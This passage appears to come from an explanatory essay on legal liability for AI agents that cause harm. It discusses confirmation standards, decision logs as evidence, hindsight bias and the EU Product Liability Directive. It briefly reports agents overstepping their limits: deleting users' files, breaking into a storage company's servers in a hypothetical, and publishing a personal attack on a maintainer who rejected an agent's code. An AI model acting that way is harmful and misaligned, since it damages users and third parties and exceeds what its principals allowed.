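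The case of Gaubert's 29 worktrees is a harder test. Yao would have a court examine the step that caused the harm and use the log to determine whether the user had set a broad goal, whether the agent's steps connected that goal to the harmful action, whether the action fell within the agent's permissions, and whether it was a high-risk action taken without confirmation. Gaubert had asked for a clean-up, the loop was a way of doing it, and he approved the command on the screen. If approving a line of code counts as confirmation, Anthropic met this part of the standard even though Gaubert lost his work. If it doesn't, the court has to decide what an ordinary user would have understood, which is the sort of judgment the standard was supposed to avoid.

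Under Yao's proposal, a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear part of the blame, provided the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Leaving a default switched on would hardly qualify. Even when the user chose the mode knowingly, Yao says, permission to send replies autonomously doesn't extend to inventing damaging claims about other people. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code, and its operator hadn't read the post.

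The standard calls for the user's confirmation even where an automated check may work better, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Yao allows outside checks during a task, but only in addition to confirmation. The user is still needed when an instruction is unclear, because an automated check can recognize a destructive command but may be unable to tell whether this user wanted to keep the Harbour files. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmations and stop reading them, and that researchers have not yet tested the standard.

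### Records of a decision

If the Harbour user sues, a court has to reconstruct a choice that took the assistant a few seconds. These records would help:

| What the court needs to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|
| What the assistant knew | The user's messages and every file the assistant had opened, with times |
| Which readings it considered | Its list of possible intents, or its written plan |
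| How it weighed them | Its probabilities, its estimates of the losses and the thresholds in its settings |
| Whether it could have asked | Whether the user was active, how urgent the task was and which mode was on |
| What the user approved | The exact words on the screen and how long the user took to respond |

A program like REVOIR, which lists possible intents and scores them, produces the second and third kinds of record as it works. Most agents don't list or score intents. They may leave some written reasoning, but IMDA warns that it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision, and IMDA's working group did not settle how courts should treat such reasoning.

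In the hypothetical case of Alice, the agent's written reasoning could help her because it suggests that a more carefully worded instruction probably wouldn't have stopped the agent from breaking into the storage company's servers.

A court could rely less on the agent's own explanation by having an expert rerun the request many times. If the same version of the agent asks in 45 runs out of 50, the deletion looks like a rare lapse. If it never asks, the fault lies in the design. This test works only if the company has kept the model, its settings and a copy of what the agent could see. These records take up storage and may expose private files, so a company could reasonably keep full records only for irreversible actions.

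Records also have to be trustworthy, and Yao notes that the company most likely to be liable is often the one that controls them. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, offers one solution in IMDA's collection of case studies. Its payroll agent can act only within limits that a human resources director sets each month. The system records every step, including the actions it blocks, in a ledger that nobody can alter.

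### The agent's estimates as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI system operates to judge the people behind it. They call this method Operational Agency and describe it as a legal fiction, something the law treats as true because doing so is useful. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A diagram of the links between developers, deployers, users and AI systems then helps the court divide the blame. The AI gets no rights or duties and remains property.

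If the assistant deleted the files after recording a 10 per cent chance that the Harbour user wanted them kept, this approach would treat the estimate as evidence that the company could foresee the loss. That seems fair for a negligence claim, because the company's own product had detected a risk and the company could have programmed it to ask. The estimate would be weak evidence of recklessness, since it doesn't show that any employee knew about the risk. The company also couldn't easily reply that the assistant acted by itself. Yao points to a California law, approved in October 2025, that rules out an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence.

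The estimate could also be wrong. Models are often overconfident, so a recorded probability of 99.9 per cent shouldn't clear the company. A large number of estimates is better evidence than one. If users objected to a tenth of the deletions that the assistant had rated 99.9 per cent safe, the company had good reason to stop trusting those ratings.

Using records as evidence gives companies a reason not to keep them. Suppose 100 users each claim 1,000 dollars for a lost folder. Full records would prove the company at fault in 60 cases and clear it in the other 40, so it would pay 60,000 dollars. Without records, perhaps only 20 users could prove their case, and the company would save 40,000 dollars. If the court presumed fault wherever records were missing, the company would pay 100,000 dollars without records, so keeping them would save it 40,000. Yao supports a remedy of this kind. A court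 could treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design and make the party that controlled them prove it wasn't at fault.

This doesn't deal with a company that keeps perfect logs of an assistant that never estimates anything. Judging the company by the estimate a reasonable assistant would have made solves that problem, because the company then gains nothing from using an assistant that doesn't measure risk. Good estimates can also help the company defend itself by showing that the assistant asked whenever the risk was substantial.

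### Judging after the loss

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A judge reading the message about the Harbour folder already knows that "clean up" meant "keep".

Lawsuits make this worse because they involve only the cases that went wrong. Suppose the assistant handles 950,000 clear requests and misreads one in 10,000. It makes 95 wrong deletions, which cost users 96,900 dollars, and any of them could end up in court. The assistant couldn't tell those 95 requests from the rest, so it would have had to ask about every request to prevent the errors, which would have cost 1.9 million dollars. But a judge looking at one of the 95 might well think that a 2-dollar question was an obvious precaution.

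A court could correct for this by giving independent reviewers the log up to the moment before the deletion, mixed with logs of similar requests where deletion was right. Without knowing how any of the requests ended, the reviewers would say which ones the agent should have asked about. If they picked the disputed request no more often than the others, that request probably looked clear at the time. This would be expensive for a dispute over a single folder, but could make sense when many users sue over the same design.

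A fixed rule reduces the influence of hindsight because the court only has to establish whether the action was on the list and whether the user confirmed it. Hindsight can still affect the second question, since a warning tends to look inadequate once somebody has missed it.

### European rules on disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with the problem of proof and treats software as a product. According to IMDA, it applies from 9 December 2026, so it won't cover assistants already on sale by then.

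A claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which matters when the evidence is a log of commands and scores.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. With a very complex product, if proving the defect or its link to the damage would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only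 has to show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to clean up her pictures and it permanently deletes her family photographs. She could seek the log and the company's tests of how the assistant handles that phrase, and if the company withheld them, she wouldn't have to prove the defect. She would still have to prove the loss of the photographs. The Harbour user wouldn't get this help, because the directive doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. It would exclude Gaubert's worktrees for the same reason.

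The directive also leaves a gap that benefits companies that keep few records. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a court probably couldn't presume a defect merely because the assistant never recorded its estimates. The owner of the photographs might then do better to rely on the provision for complex products and argue that, without those records, she can't reasonably be expected to prove more than that a defect is likely.
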